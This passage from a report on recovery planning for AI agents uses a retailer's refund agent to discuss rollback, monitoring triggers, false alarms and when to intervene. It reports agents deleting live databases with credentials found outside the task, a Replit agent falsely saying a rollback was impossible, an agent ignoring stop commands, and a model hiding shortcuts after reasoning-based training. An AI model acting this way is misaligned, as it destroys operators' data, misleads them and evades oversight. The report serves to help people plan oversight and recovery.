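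*SagaLLM* (2025) applies the method to groups of AI agents, using saved inputs, outputs and reasoning to work out what to reverse. According to *POLAR* (2026), it composes its compensating actions when it builds the workflow. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticizes SagaLLM for relying on a language model, which can make things up, for some of these operations. POLAR also describes STRATUS, whose undo agent keeps executed actions in a stack and can revert them.

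Actions are also harder to undo when several agents work at once. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that compensating for one agent's actions may require coordination with the others. For example, if a second agent has already ordered stock because of a return that the first agent recorded, removing the record does not cancel the order.

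### Two deleted databases

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion of its live database to 24 April 2026. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system when it encountered a credential mismatch. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, written before the recovery, PocketOS's founder, Crane, says the agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

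The agent deleted the volume using an access key that it found in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the key to manage web addresses, but the key also allowed its holder to delete live data. Railway's system carried out the agent's single command in nine seconds, without asking for confirmation. The backups that PocketOS relied on were in the same volume, so the agent deleted them too.

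Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but more than thirty hours later Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. He restored the service from the newest backup he could use, which was three months old. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that on 27 April Railway's chief executive told him the company had recovered the data, apparently in full.

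Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The company keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not a customer sets up backups, and these presumably made the recovery possible. The agent's command had also made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Crane complains that Railway didn't offer keys with narrower powers, but Abdelwahab says it did and that it made the broadest key the easiest to create.

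Railway's website had allowed 48 hours to cancel a deletion, but a deletion command sent by a program took effect at once. A list of actions would have needed a separate row for each method, showing how long the deletion could be cancelled. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both.

In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a company whose AI tools build software from written instructions, deleted a live database that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was using. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the rollback worked. According to The Stack, Replit had already documented that rollbacks covered database changes and warned that they discard everything done after the checkpoint. Lemkin thought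 the agent had either invented its answer or not known about the option, according to Fortune (2025). Replit's chief executive said afterwards that the company was separating test databases from live ones and improving its rollback systems.

A model can give a confident answer about backups without having checked the backup system or even having access to it. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have started rebuilding data that still existed. The opposite mistake would be worse, because someone who believes a false claim that a deletion can be undone may approve it. At PocketOS, people who could see the hosting account directly also thought for days that the recent data might be gone. The retailer's plan should therefore require an engineer to attempt a restore whatever the agent reports, using a separate copy so that a failed attempt causes no further damage.

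That attempt can succeed only if the backup still exists. If the agent can reach the backup, the same mistake can destroy both the backup and the original, as happened when PocketOS lost both with one command. The retailer should store its copies under a separate account and make sure that no machine the agent can read holds a key that can delete them. A written instruction to the agent isn't enough. According to Crane, the project's rules told the PocketOS agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them.

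Keeping a copy with another company also helps. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) describes how Google Cloud accidentally deleted the systems of a fund worth $124 billion. Google's copies in other regions didn't protect the fund, which recovered using a backup with a third party. In May 2026, Google Cloud took Railway itself offline by blocking its account. A business with its only backup at Railway would probably have had to wait for the two companies to resolve the problem.

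How often the retailer should copy the database depends on how many lost records its staff can reconstruct. If it makes a copy at midnight and the agent deletes the database at 3 p.m., the restored version is missing the records of 900 refunds. With hourly copies, it is missing 60 at most. Staff then have to restore the missing records from the bank's records before the agent resumes, or the agent may pay those refunds again.

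Some owners may not get their data back. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware, October 2026) describes an agent that wiped the finished season of a television show and months of work.

### Written repairs and improvised ones

The PocketOS agent deleted the database while trying to repair something else. AIR, Xiao and colleagues' incident-rule system, gives agents written repair steps to follow instead. In one of their examples, an agent controlling a simulated household robot pours a mug of coffee onto a television that is switched on.

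AIR handles this in four stages:

1. Detection: after the agent uses a tool, it checks the rules for that tool against what it can observe. Here it finds liquid on an electrical appliance.
2. Containment: the agent follows the rule and switches the television off.
3. Repair: it cleans up the coffee, and AIR ends the original task.
4. Prevention: the agent writes a new rule that will block similar plans before it acts on them.

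Like repair, prevention succeeded more than 95% of the time. Xiao and colleagues also ran the same tasks three times and let each agent add or refine rules between rounds. Incidents fell from 54 to 6 to 0 for the coding agent, from 67 to 5 to 2 for the household agent and from 8 to 1 to 0 for an agent that used a web browser. Since the tasks didn't change, the results show that the agents could stop repeating known mistakes, which is easier than avoiding new ones. AIR also raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, although its checks made them take about 40% longer.

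Xiao and colleagues then removed the written repair steps, so the agent had to work out its own response to each incident. The share of successful repairs fell from 92.3% to 81.0% for the household agent and from 97.7% to 76.6% for the browser agent. Repairs also took about 30% longer. The 97.7% figure matches 43 repairs out of the 44 incidents that AIR detected. AIR missed another three, so the gap between the two methods may be smaller than it looks. All the agents ran on GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced, and a stronger model may improvise better. Still, the written steps took little work to prepare and helped both agents.

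Written repair steps can't undo every action. For the coding agent, Xiao and colleagues marked repair as not applicable in 18 of the 25 kinds of incident, including deleting sensitive files and posting them online. For these, they could only try to prevent a repeat. When they had a language model write the rules, some rules included restoring a deleted file, which was impossible. Checking each repair step against the list of actions would catch such instructions before deployment.

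Planners can also use the list to check whether a repair fully undoes an action. Under AIR's sample rule, the agent repairs the exposure of a sensitive file by deleting the stray copy. By Waghmare and Sufi's third requirement, this is a full restoration only if nobody outside opened the copy first.

### When stopping does harm

Stopping the refund agent is safe for a day or so because its customers can wait, but the car-rental firms that used PocketOS needed their bookings immediately. On the Saturday after the deletion, people arrived to collect their cars and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and email confirmations. The firms would have faced much the same problem if PocketOS had switched off a working system because it suspected an error.

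The retailer can look for this problem by asking, for each action on its list, what happens if nobody does it for an hour, a day or a week. Suppose the agent also cancels orders, and the delivery van leaves at 4 p.m. If the supervisor stops the agent at 3:30, customers who asked to cancel will receive and pay for goods they don't want. Refunds can wait in a queue, but somebody has to take over the cancellations within half an hour. A stop can also leave a task half done. If the block arrives after the agent marks an order as refunded but before it pays the customer, the claim disappears from the queue, so the payment program should look for such orders as soon as it applies the block.

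A fallback has to work without whatever has failed. The retailer's clerks are little help if they copy account numbers from the same faulty database. At their normal pace, they would send two refunds an hour to strangers, or one in ten. They need to check the account holder's name with the bank or ask the customer for the number again. A car-rental firm could download the next day's bookings every evening and then hand out most of Saturday's cars from the list. An older version of the model can also serve as a fallback if it doesn't share the fault and its developer hasn't withdrawn it from all customers.

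The fallback also needs enough capacity, both during the stop and afterwards. With only the clerks working, the queue grows by forty customers an hour, so 320 are waiting after eight hours. If the agent returns and can process eighty an hour, it needs sixteen hours to clear the backlog alone, or eight if the clerks keep helping. The retailer may want the clerks to start with the customers who are owed the most or have waited longest. The clerks also need to be able to log in to the payment system and know how to use it, which they may have forgotten if the agent has done the work for a year.

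The clerks then have to record their work in the main system. After PocketOS restored the three-month-old backup, its newest customers were missing from the database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected the clean-up to take weeks. In eight hours, the retailer's clerks will have paid 160 refunds by hand, and the agent may repeat any that they haven't entered in the payment log before it restarts.

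## Setting triggers from what monitoring can show

The retailer can't block payments, restore a database or call in the clerks until a person or a program notices that something is wrong. What they can notice, and how soon, depends on the signals the retailer collects. This table lists six kinds, with plausible delays for the refund agent:

| Signal | In the refund case | Delay | What it misses |
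|---|---|---|---|
| Output check | A program compares the account holder's name with the customer's | Seconds | Errors that leave the name correct, such as a refund of twice the right amount |
| Action log | The payment program records each refund and each change to a customer's record | Seconds to write, but hours if nobody reads it | Whether the action was right |
| The model's written reasoning | A second model reads the notes that the agent writes before it pays | Seconds | Anything the agent leaves out |
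| Drift statistics | The share of refunds that the agent pays as exceptions to the policy | Hours to days | Single errors, and which refunds are wrong |
| User complaints | A customer reports that the money never came | Two days | Errors that customers don't notice or that benefit them |
| Outcome data | The accounts team compares refunds with returned goods at the end of the month | Up to a month | Harm that nobody records |

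An output check can stop a single payment, but it covers only part of the agent's work. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK's nuclear regulator, points out that if a conventional program could work out the right answer for every input, it would be used instead of the AI. Some wrong outputs are also so plausible that they show no symptom. Adelard warns against reading the model's own confidence score as a probability, which limits its use in filling this gap. A score of 0.98 doesn't mean that 2% of refunds are wrong, and because the score usually depends on the same model, one fault can affect both the output and the score.

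A log is useful only if somebody reads it in time and the agent can't change it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a financial firm's agent that exported 45,000 customer records after receiving a request phrased as routine administration. The system logged the export only after the data had left. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) argues that companies should protect the software that records and displays an agent's actions as carefully as any other security system, because an agent that can alter the record can hide what it did. He adds that current agents are still fairly bad at hiding things and have left plenty of evidence behind. The retailer also has the bank's list of payments as a second record, which the agent can't edit.

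Complaints come from people who are harmed by an error and notice it. A customer who receives money they weren't owed has no reason to complain, so the retailer wouldn't have heard from the customer who talked Amla's agent into a refund. Drift statistics can catch that kind of error, but slowly. Suppose the share of refunds that the agent pays outside the normal return period rises from 4% to 6%. Checking refunds one at a time doesn't reveal the change, because a clerk might have approved any one of them. The retailer needs about 860 refunds, or fourteen hours' worth, before a rise of that size is three standard errors above the normal level and unlikely to be chance.

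### From the first sign to a stop

Detection is only the first part of the delay. Rein links to OpenAI's account of an agent that used the internet's address-lookup system to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the agent within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but OpenAI didn't stop the run until 2.5 hours after the review began. On the same timetable, the faulty refund agent would send about 17 payments to strangers, only two of them before the review began. A rule that blocks payments during the review would therefore help the retailer much more than a faster monitor, which would make little difference.

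Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes asynchronous monitoring, which examines an agent's actions afterwards, from blocking interventions, such as sealed-off test environments and classifiers that can stop an action. The retailer can rely on asynchronous monitoring for edits to the clerks' instructions, because the supervisor can restore the old version. Asynchronous monitoring catches a faulty email only after it has been sent, so it can only prevent the next one.

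Public records of AI incidents contain many cases in which people noticed too late or couldn't stop the system. Wang and colleagues started with 3,754 records from two collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. They searched for the names of known agent products, for an "agentic" tag, and for "agent" or "bot" in the titles, which left 950 candidates once they had removed duplicates. They then checked the linked news reports and excluded 255 cases in which the product wasn't an agent, it had caused no harm, or the harm hadn't arisen between the agent and the people using or encountering it. That left 695 incidents, which they sorted by type of failure and by how much the agent did on its own:

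| What went wrong | Incidents (of 695) | User involved at each step | Agent taking the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or people | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| People could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the agent, or to hand over to a person, failed | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| The people affected could not undo the harm or get it put right | 42 | 22 | 20 |

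One incident can appear in several rows, so the rows don't add up to a total. The 152 unnoticed errors are 22% of the incidents, but that doesn't mean an agent's error has a 22% chance of going unnoticed. Somebody eventually noticed and reported every incident in the collection, so errors that nobody found are missing. The search also missed some relevant cases. Wang and colleagues checked a random 280 of the records it had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests the search missed more than 200 in all.

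The second row is the most lopsided, with 54 of its 60 incidents involving agents that took the lead. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion from such differences, partly because these incidents are mostly recent and journalists choose what to report. But a simple explanation for this one is that an agent working alone can finish before anybody looks. The deletion at PocketOS, which is in this group, took nine seconds. For actions like that, the trigger has to come before the action. The third row includes an agent that began deleting a Meta employee's emails in bulk and carried on despite repeated stop commands from her phone. She had to end the program at her computer, and by then more than 200 emails were gone. So after a trigger fires, somebody has to check that the agent has stopped.

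### What is wrong, where it began and what would fix it

A trigger shows that something is probably wrong. It usually doesn't show where the error started or which repair would work, and each of these requires different evidence. Adelard similarly distinguishes between detecting an error, explaining it, controlling it (preventing more harm while the error remains) and correcting it. Confusing these can be dangerous, because a system can correctly detect that something has happened and still respond badly, as a Cruise robotaxi did in 2023 when it misclassified the type of collision.

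In the refund case, two mismatched names are enough evidence to block payments but not to identify the cause. Suppose the bank changed how it reports names at 1:50 p.m. and the database update ran at 2:00. An engineer can compare the account numbers on the mismatched orders with those in the previous night's copy of the database. If they differ, the update probably changed them. If they are the same, the bank's new format is the more likely cause. The engineer also needs the time of the first bad record to choose an earlier checkpoint.

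Even when the diagnosis is correct, the repair still needs to be tested. The engineer should correct the records in a separate copy, rerun the stray refunds there, and check that they reach the right accounts. The test should also include some refunds that were correct before the repair, especially when the repair changes the model itself. Adelard warns that nobody can feasibly predict the effects of such a change, and that these effects may seem unrelated to what the engineers altered.

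### When most alarms are false

*Keeping an Eye on AI* treats monitoring as signal detection, in which an overseer gathers cues until there is enough evidence to step in. The cues have to be available in time, and the overseer has to notice them and interpret them correctly. The overseer can miss a real failure or raise a false alarm about a sound run. With the same monitor, lowering the alarm threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

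Interpretation is difficult when failures are rare. Suppose the retailer has a second model read the whole record of each refund, and call each refund a run. In normal operation, one run in 1,000 fails. The monitor flags 95% of failing runs and 2% of sound ones. A million runs would give these results:

| | Failing runs | Sound runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 950 | 19,980 | 20,930 |
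| No alarm | 50 | 979,020 | 979,070 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 20,930 alarms are true. As a formula:

P(failure | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999) ≈ 0.045

So about 4.5% of alarms are true, or one in 22, even though the monitor catches nearly every failure. An alarm is still informative, because a flagged run has a 4.5% chance of being a failure, compared with 0.1% for runs overall. Catching every failing run would raise the share of true alarms only to 4.8%. Cutting false alarms from 2% to 0.1% of sound runs would raise it to 49%.

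At sixty refunds an hour, the retailer would get about thirty alarms a day, of which one or two would be real. If the supervisor spends two minutes on each, she needs an hour a day, which is manageable. She can open the record, hold that one payment and ask the bank who owns the account. But if every alarm blocked all payments for a thirty-minute review, the agent would be out of service for fifteen hours a day. If every alarm led the program to restore the database, it would erase customers' changes about 29 times a day in response to false alarms. An alarm that is right one time in 22 justifies a closer check, but not a step the retailer can't undo. For actions in between, the evidence required depends on the harm of acting wrongly compared with the harm of waiting.

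A closer check can make the evidence much stronger. If the check is as accurate as the monitor and its mistakes are independent of the monitor's, it will confirm about 903 of the 950 true alarms and only 400 of the false ones, so 69% of the confirmed alarms will be true. Independence is hard to get, though, because two monitors that read the same faulty customer database will tend to make the same mistakes, so the supervisor should ask the bank.

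An alarm is also more likely to be true during an incident. While the database error sends one refund in ten to a stranger, 84% of alarms are true. The supervisor doesn't know the failure rate, but she can count alarms. The monitor normally raises a little over one an hour, and nearly seven during the database error. If alarms are independent, six or more in the same clock hour will occur by chance about once in 26 days, while the database error will produce that many in about two hours out of three. It would be reasonable for the retailer to block payments when the count for a clock hour reaches six.

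False alarms can also come in clusters, for instance when a bank changes its format, so even six alarms in an hour wouldn't justify restoring the database.

The supervisor may stop taking the alarms seriously. *Keeping an Eye on AI* points out that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, and that productivity targets can reward them for accepting an AI system's outputs quickly. Someone who sees 21 false alarms for every real one will be tempted to dismiss the next one. The retailer can help by telling her how earlier alarms turned out, and by not judging her on how fast she clears them.

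### Signals that change their meaning

These calculations assume the monitor stays as accurate as when the retailer measured it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a signal became misleading because Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

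Suppose the retailer's monitor searches the agent's reasoning for signs that it plans to skip a policy check, and raises 100 alarms a week. After an update to a model with this kind of training, the alarms might fall to 39 while hidden shortcuts became more common. The supervisor would think the agent had improved. The retailer can't see how the developer trained the model, so it should ask, and treat a sudden drop in alarms after an update as a reason to investigate.

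Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses incidents at Anthropic similar to Google's accident (CoT is chain of thought, the model's written reasoning). After such an incident, staff may miss misbehaviour, or see it and wrongly conclude that it was unintentional. If a developer uses an affected model's reasoning to start training a later one, the later model may inherit part of the problem. Redwood Research also notes that Anthropic doesn't rely much on chain-of-thought monitoring for the claims in its risk report.

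The evaluation group METR had wider doubts about Anthropic's monitoring. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Misalignment here means a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

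The review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so it gives reasons for doubt without measuring how often the monitoring fails. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions. The withheld examples are the most worrying part for a deployer, because a company that read only the public version would have thought better of the monitoring than Jurkovic and colleagues did.

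The retailer should therefore measure how many errors its monitor catches. After every model change, an engineer can plant known errors among test refunds and count how many the monitor flags. A small test leaves the true rate uncertain. If the monitor flags 19 out of 20 errors, its measured rate is 95%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 75%. If it flags 190 out of 200, the plausible range starts at about 91%. The test also covers only errors that somebody thought of, so at least one trigger should use evidence from outside the model, such as the bank's records.

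### Writing the trigger down

For the name check, the finished trigger might look like this:

| Part | Refund trigger |
|---|---|
| Observable condition | Two mismatches in one hour between the bank's name for the account holder and the name on the order |
| Date | Tested on 3 March with the current model; retest by 3 June, or sooner if the model or the bank's format changes |
| Owner | The payments analyst, with a named deputy |
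| False-alarm rate | About three a day when nothing is wrong |
| Missing data | If the bank sends no names for ten minutes, hold all refunds |
| Conflicting data | Block payments if the bank's record shows mismatches, even if the retailer's database looks normal; restore nothing until an engineer has compared the two |

A trigger condition is observable if two people with the same data would agree on whether the system has met it. "The agent behaves unusually" fails this test, and even a carefully considered threshold for a model's abilities can fail it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But even with extensive non-public data, METR could say only that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If a recovery rule depends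 on a threshold like that, the plan should also name the person who decides in doubtful cases and the deadline for deciding.

One person should own the trigger and keep it accurate, which is a separate job from responding when it fires. *Keeping an Eye on AI* tried its planning template on a hiring system and found two official overseers, with a risk that each would leave the work to the other. The owner should also get the head of payments to approve the false-alarm rate. Three false stops a day, with reviews of up to thirty minutes each, could interrupt the retailer's service for an hour and a half, so she may prefer a higher threshold.

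A recovery plan needs a rule for missing data because a broken monitor looks the same as one that has found no problems. If the bank's name service fails and the program treats a missing reply as no mismatch, the agent can keep paying strangers without setting off an alarm. The ten-minute limit lets about ten refunds go out unchecked. The program can also submit a dummy refund with a wrong name every hour and alert the analyst if the monitor doesn't flag it within a minute.

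When data sources conflict, someone has to decide which to trust. The operators at Three Mile Island had to choose between a valve light and other readings during the accident. The retailer can decide beforehand that the bank's record is enough to justify a payment block, but the engineer should phone a few affected customers and ask whose accounts they are before anyone restores the database.

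## Choosing whether to act, wait or ask

When the name check fires, the retailer can act at once, wait for more evidence or ask somebody. The payment program has only a minute, so the retailer has to settle the choice in advance. It needs four estimates:

- p, the chance that the error is real and won't resolve itself;
- L, the loss if the error stays;
- r, the share of that loss that the action prevents;
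- C, the cost of the action, including any harm it is likely to do.

Acting pays if the expected saving is greater than the cost:

p × r × L > C

Suppose a database update goes wrong once a month, and the name check also stops payments about three times a day when nothing is wrong. Only one stop in 91 is then justified, so p is about 0.011. After a bad update, the retailer would lose $14,400 over two days if nobody stopped the payments. The block prevents all but about $100 of that, so r is 0.99. The expected saving is 0.011 × 0.99 × $14,400, or $157. A thirty-minute block delays about thirty refunds, and if each delay costs a dollar in phone calls and goodwill, C is $30. The expected saving is greater than C, so the program should block payments even though most blocks will be unnecessary.

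Restoring the database needs stronger evidence. The expected saving is still about $157, but replacing the lost changes might cost $2,000. At that cost, a restore saves money on average only when p is above 0.14. If an engineer has found wrong account numbers in the records, p is close to 1 and the restore is worth considering.

### How often agents correct themselves

Unlike a faulty database, which stays faulty until somebody repairs it, an agent may notice and correct its own mistake, which lowers p. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from ReInBench, a dataset in which Duan and colleagues collected 1,403 errors from 1,259 recorded runs. In 986 of the runs, agents worked with browsers, documents and spreadsheets on a desktop computer. In the other 273, an agent carried out tasks on websites. Two language models marked where each error began and where, if anywhere, the agent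 corrected it. Three researchers then checked every label, though they could see the models' answers.

| Model and task | Errors | Resolved without help | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, desktop | 588 | 268 | 45.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, desktop | 343 | 226 | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5, desktop | 271 | 165 | 60.9% |
| All desktop tasks | 1,202 | 659 | 54.8% |
| GPT-5, websites | 201 | 66 | 32.8% |

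The gap between desktop and web tasks doesn't prove that agents recover less easily on websites. A different model did the web tasks, and the records of those runs had no screenshots, so the reviewers had less evidence when they looked for a recovery.

The median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, where a step is one action by the agent and its result. But the slowest recoveries took 78 and 48 steps, so a supervisor may wait a long time for the agent to recover.

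Fixing only some of their errors didn't seem to help agents finish their tasks. Among 727 runs that contained errors, agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they resolved every error, 20.6% when they resolved none and 18.0% when they resolved only some. The 60.0% may partly reflect easier tasks, on which agents are more likely both to fix their errors and to finish. Still, if an agent corrects one mistake but leaves another unresolved, its supervisor has little reason to relax.

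Duan and colleagues also tried to predict, at the moment of an error, whether the agent would resolve it. Their method, ReCoF, uses the task and up to five recent steps. For Sonnet 4.5, it flagged 64% of the errors that the agent never resolved, and 72% of its flags were right, although that second figure varied a lot between repeated runs. Asking a language model directly worked almost as well, flagging 57% of the unresolved errors, with 72% of flags right. The researchers gave both methods the step at which the error occurred, an advantage that a live monitor lacks.

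Current models may also recover at different rates from these figures, and the researchers counted an error as unresolved if the run ended before the agent fixed it. The data include no interventions, so they can help estimate p but not r or C.

### The same evidence in two workflows

Sonnet 4.5 resolved 65.9% of its errors, so p is 0.341 for a confirmed error. Suppose the retailer's agent has this record, and a clerk needs four minutes to interrupt it and correct a mistake. The correction always works, so r is 1. In one job the agent drafts a weekly refund report, and in the other it is about to email several hundred customers.

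| Job | L, in minutes of staff time | p × r × L | C | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft the report | 10, to correct the draft | 3.41 | 4 | Wait |
| Send the email as the next step | 100, to answer confused replies | 34.1 | 4 | Act |

The retailer needs opposite rules for the two rows, even though the agent's record is the same in both. The break-even loss is 11.7 minutes. If the retailer used one rule for both, "step in whenever the agent makes an error" would waste the clerk's time on reports, and "let the agent sort it out" would let bad emails go out.

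For the email, 0.341 is too low. It counts an error as resolved even if the agent corrects it many steps later, and a correction after the email has gone out doesn't prevent the confusion. The retailer should use the chance that the agent won't resolve the error before the irreversible step, which is probably close to 1 when that step comes next. The higher probability doesn't change the decision in the table, but it would if the loss were only six minutes. The clerk would then wait at p = 0.341 and act at p = 0.9.

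An unconfirmed error lowers p. If the warning comes from a monitor whose alarms are right one time in 22, p can't be higher than 0.045, even if the agent never corrects itself in time. The expected saving on the email is then at most 4.5 minutes, barely more than the time it takes to step in. Reading the email before it goes out takes a minute and would be a better use of the clerk's time.

A predictor like ReCoF is useful only for medium-sized losses. If its results for Sonnet 4.5 hold, p rises to about 0.72 when ReCoF flags an error and falls to about 0.18 when it doesn't. With a four-minute interruption, the flag changes the decision when the loss is between about 6 and 22 minutes. The loss for the report is in this range, so the clerk should correct the error if ReCoF flags it and leave it alone otherwise. She should wait if the loss is smaller than this and act if it is larger, whether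 or not ReCoF flags the error.

### The value of one more observation

The clerk can also watch the agent for two more steps before deciding. About half of the recoveries came within two steps, so by then an agent like Sonnet 4.5 will have resolved roughly 33% of its errors. If the error in the report is still there, p rises from 0.341 to about 0.51, and the expected saving is 5.1 minutes, which is more than the time it takes to step in. The clerk should therefore wait two steps and step in if the error remains.

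Waiting can be worthwhile even when acting at once would pay. It saves the cost of the action if the error resolves itself in the meantime, but the action may prevent less of the loss when it comes later. Let s be the chance that the next observation shows the action to be unnecessary, and r′ the share of the loss that the action can still prevent afterwards. The clerk should wait if:

s × C > p × (r − r′) × L

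Any time spent watching goes on the right-hand side. For a loss of 20 minutes, acting at once saves 6.8 minutes on average and takes four. Waiting two steps saves 0.33 × 4, or 1.3 minutes. So the clerk should wait only if the delay loses less than about a fifth of what she could have saved. With the email, the delay loses all of it, so waiting would lose at least 34 minutes to save about one.

Asking somebody is another way to get an observation. The answer is usually more informative than two more steps of the agent's work, but it takes longer and uses a second person's time. The most important factor is whether the system can wait in a safe state. If the mail program can hold the message, r′ stays equal to r, and the only losses are the supervisor's minute and the delay to the customers. If the agent keeps working in the meantime, the answer has to arrive before the harm occurs. So for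 a doubtful error, the retailer should usually hold the step and ask, if holding it does no harm.

### What happened when researchers stepped in

Estimating r and C requires intervening and comparing the results. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Intervention Paradox*, using a small model that monitored agents and predicted whether they would fail. Given one failing run and one successful run, the model would rate the failing one as more likely to fail about 94% of the time. When the model predicted a failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or added a warning to the agent's instructions.

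On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, an agent running on MiniMax-M2.1 answered 64% correctly by itself but only 38% with rollbacks. An agent running on GLM-4.7 scored 70.3% with or without them. The predictor was accurate, but the interventions made the MiniMax-M2.1 agent much worse because they caused failures in runs that would have succeeded.

Vasudev and colleagues express this as a threshold. They call the share of failing runs that an intervention rescues r, and the share of sound runs that it spoils d. Intervention helps if the failure rate p satisfies:

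p > d / (r + d)

The threshold follows from the decision rule if the only harm from acting is to sound runs. A spoiled run loses L, the value of one task, and sound runs make up 1 − p of the total, so C is (1 − p) × d × L. Substituting this into p × r × L > C gives p × r > (1 − p) × d, which rearranges to the threshold. C is therefore likely to be higher when the agent is better.

The paper recommends estimating the threshold for a new agent with a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, run with and without intervention. In a pilot on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, an agent on Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time. Intervention turned 12% of the failing runs into successes and 56% of the successful runs into failures, which put the threshold at a failure rate of 82%. The agent failed more often than that, so intervention looked worthwhile. In the full test, adding a warning, the best-supported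 method, raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%.

The prediction was right, but the pilot was too small to estimate the threshold precisely. Its percentages match three runs of each of the 50 tasks, with only 16 successes, nine of which the intervention spoiled. With nine out of 16, the true rate could be from about 30% to 80%, which puts the threshold between 71% and 87%. The estimate of r is also uncertain. These results could justify a longer trial, but not a permanent rule.

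The retailer can check for this problem by working out the decision at both ends of the plausible range. If it doesn't know whether database updates go wrong once a month or once a year, the expected saving from a payment block could be $157 or only $13. The block costs $30, so it is worthwhile at the monthly rate but not at the yearly one, and a fixed threshold isn't justified. A cheaper action may remove the need to know the rate. Holding just the two mismatched refunds until the supervisor has looked at them costs about $2, which is worth spending at either rate. If no such action exists, the plan should name the person who will decide.

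The timing of an intervention also affects how much harm it does. On HotPotQA, nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, often when the agent already had the right answer. Vasudev and colleagues therefore suggest requiring a minimum number of steps before any intervention. They found that even perfect prediction would have added only 4 to 8 percentage points on HotPotQA, while letting the agent do each task twice and always picking the better result would have added 7 to 11. The retailer could do that with reports but not with refunds, because repeating a refund would pay the customer twice.

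A pilot gives one answer for all of an agent's runs, whereas Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, tried to decide case by case. They gave an agent outdated or missing information about its environment, then continued each run twice from the same point, once with a fresh look at its surroundings and once without. They compared the paired runs to see which ones the fresh look rescued and which it harmed, and used the results to train a program that estimates the agent's chance of success with and without the fresh look. The program checks at several points in a run and intervenes at most once, when the likely benefit outweighs a penalty for harm.

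In 300 test runs on ALFWorld, the success rate rose from 70.33% to 73.33%, which is nine more completed tasks. The program did not intervene in any run where the agent had correct information. The gain is small, and the conditions were favourable because the researchers had created the errors themselves and knew that fresh information could correct them.

The two ALFWorld studies also show why the retailer can't take its value of p from a paper. Without intervention, the Qwen-3-8B agent failed about 94% of its tasks in the full test, while Xiao, Wang and colleagues' agent failed about 30%, even with faulty information in most runs. Their agent used a larger model and could take up to 64 actions, compared with 15 for the Qwen-3-8B agent.

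### The Cruise crash of October 2023

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and stopped. It then started moving again with her underneath. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash from the car's data, in an analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. This timeline counts from the moment the robotaxi hit her:

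| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | A Nissan with a human driver hits the pedestrian in the next lane at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 | A wheel slips because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car, which is still moving |
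| 5.8 | The software registers a fault from the uneven wheel speeds and begins another stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, about 20 feet further on |

The pedestrian, who had crossed against the signal, survived with severe injuries. The driver of the Nissan fled. Exponent concluded that a human driver in the robotaxi's place would probably have hit the pedestrian too, but that an attentive human would have known that the car had hit something and wouldn't have driven on without checking.

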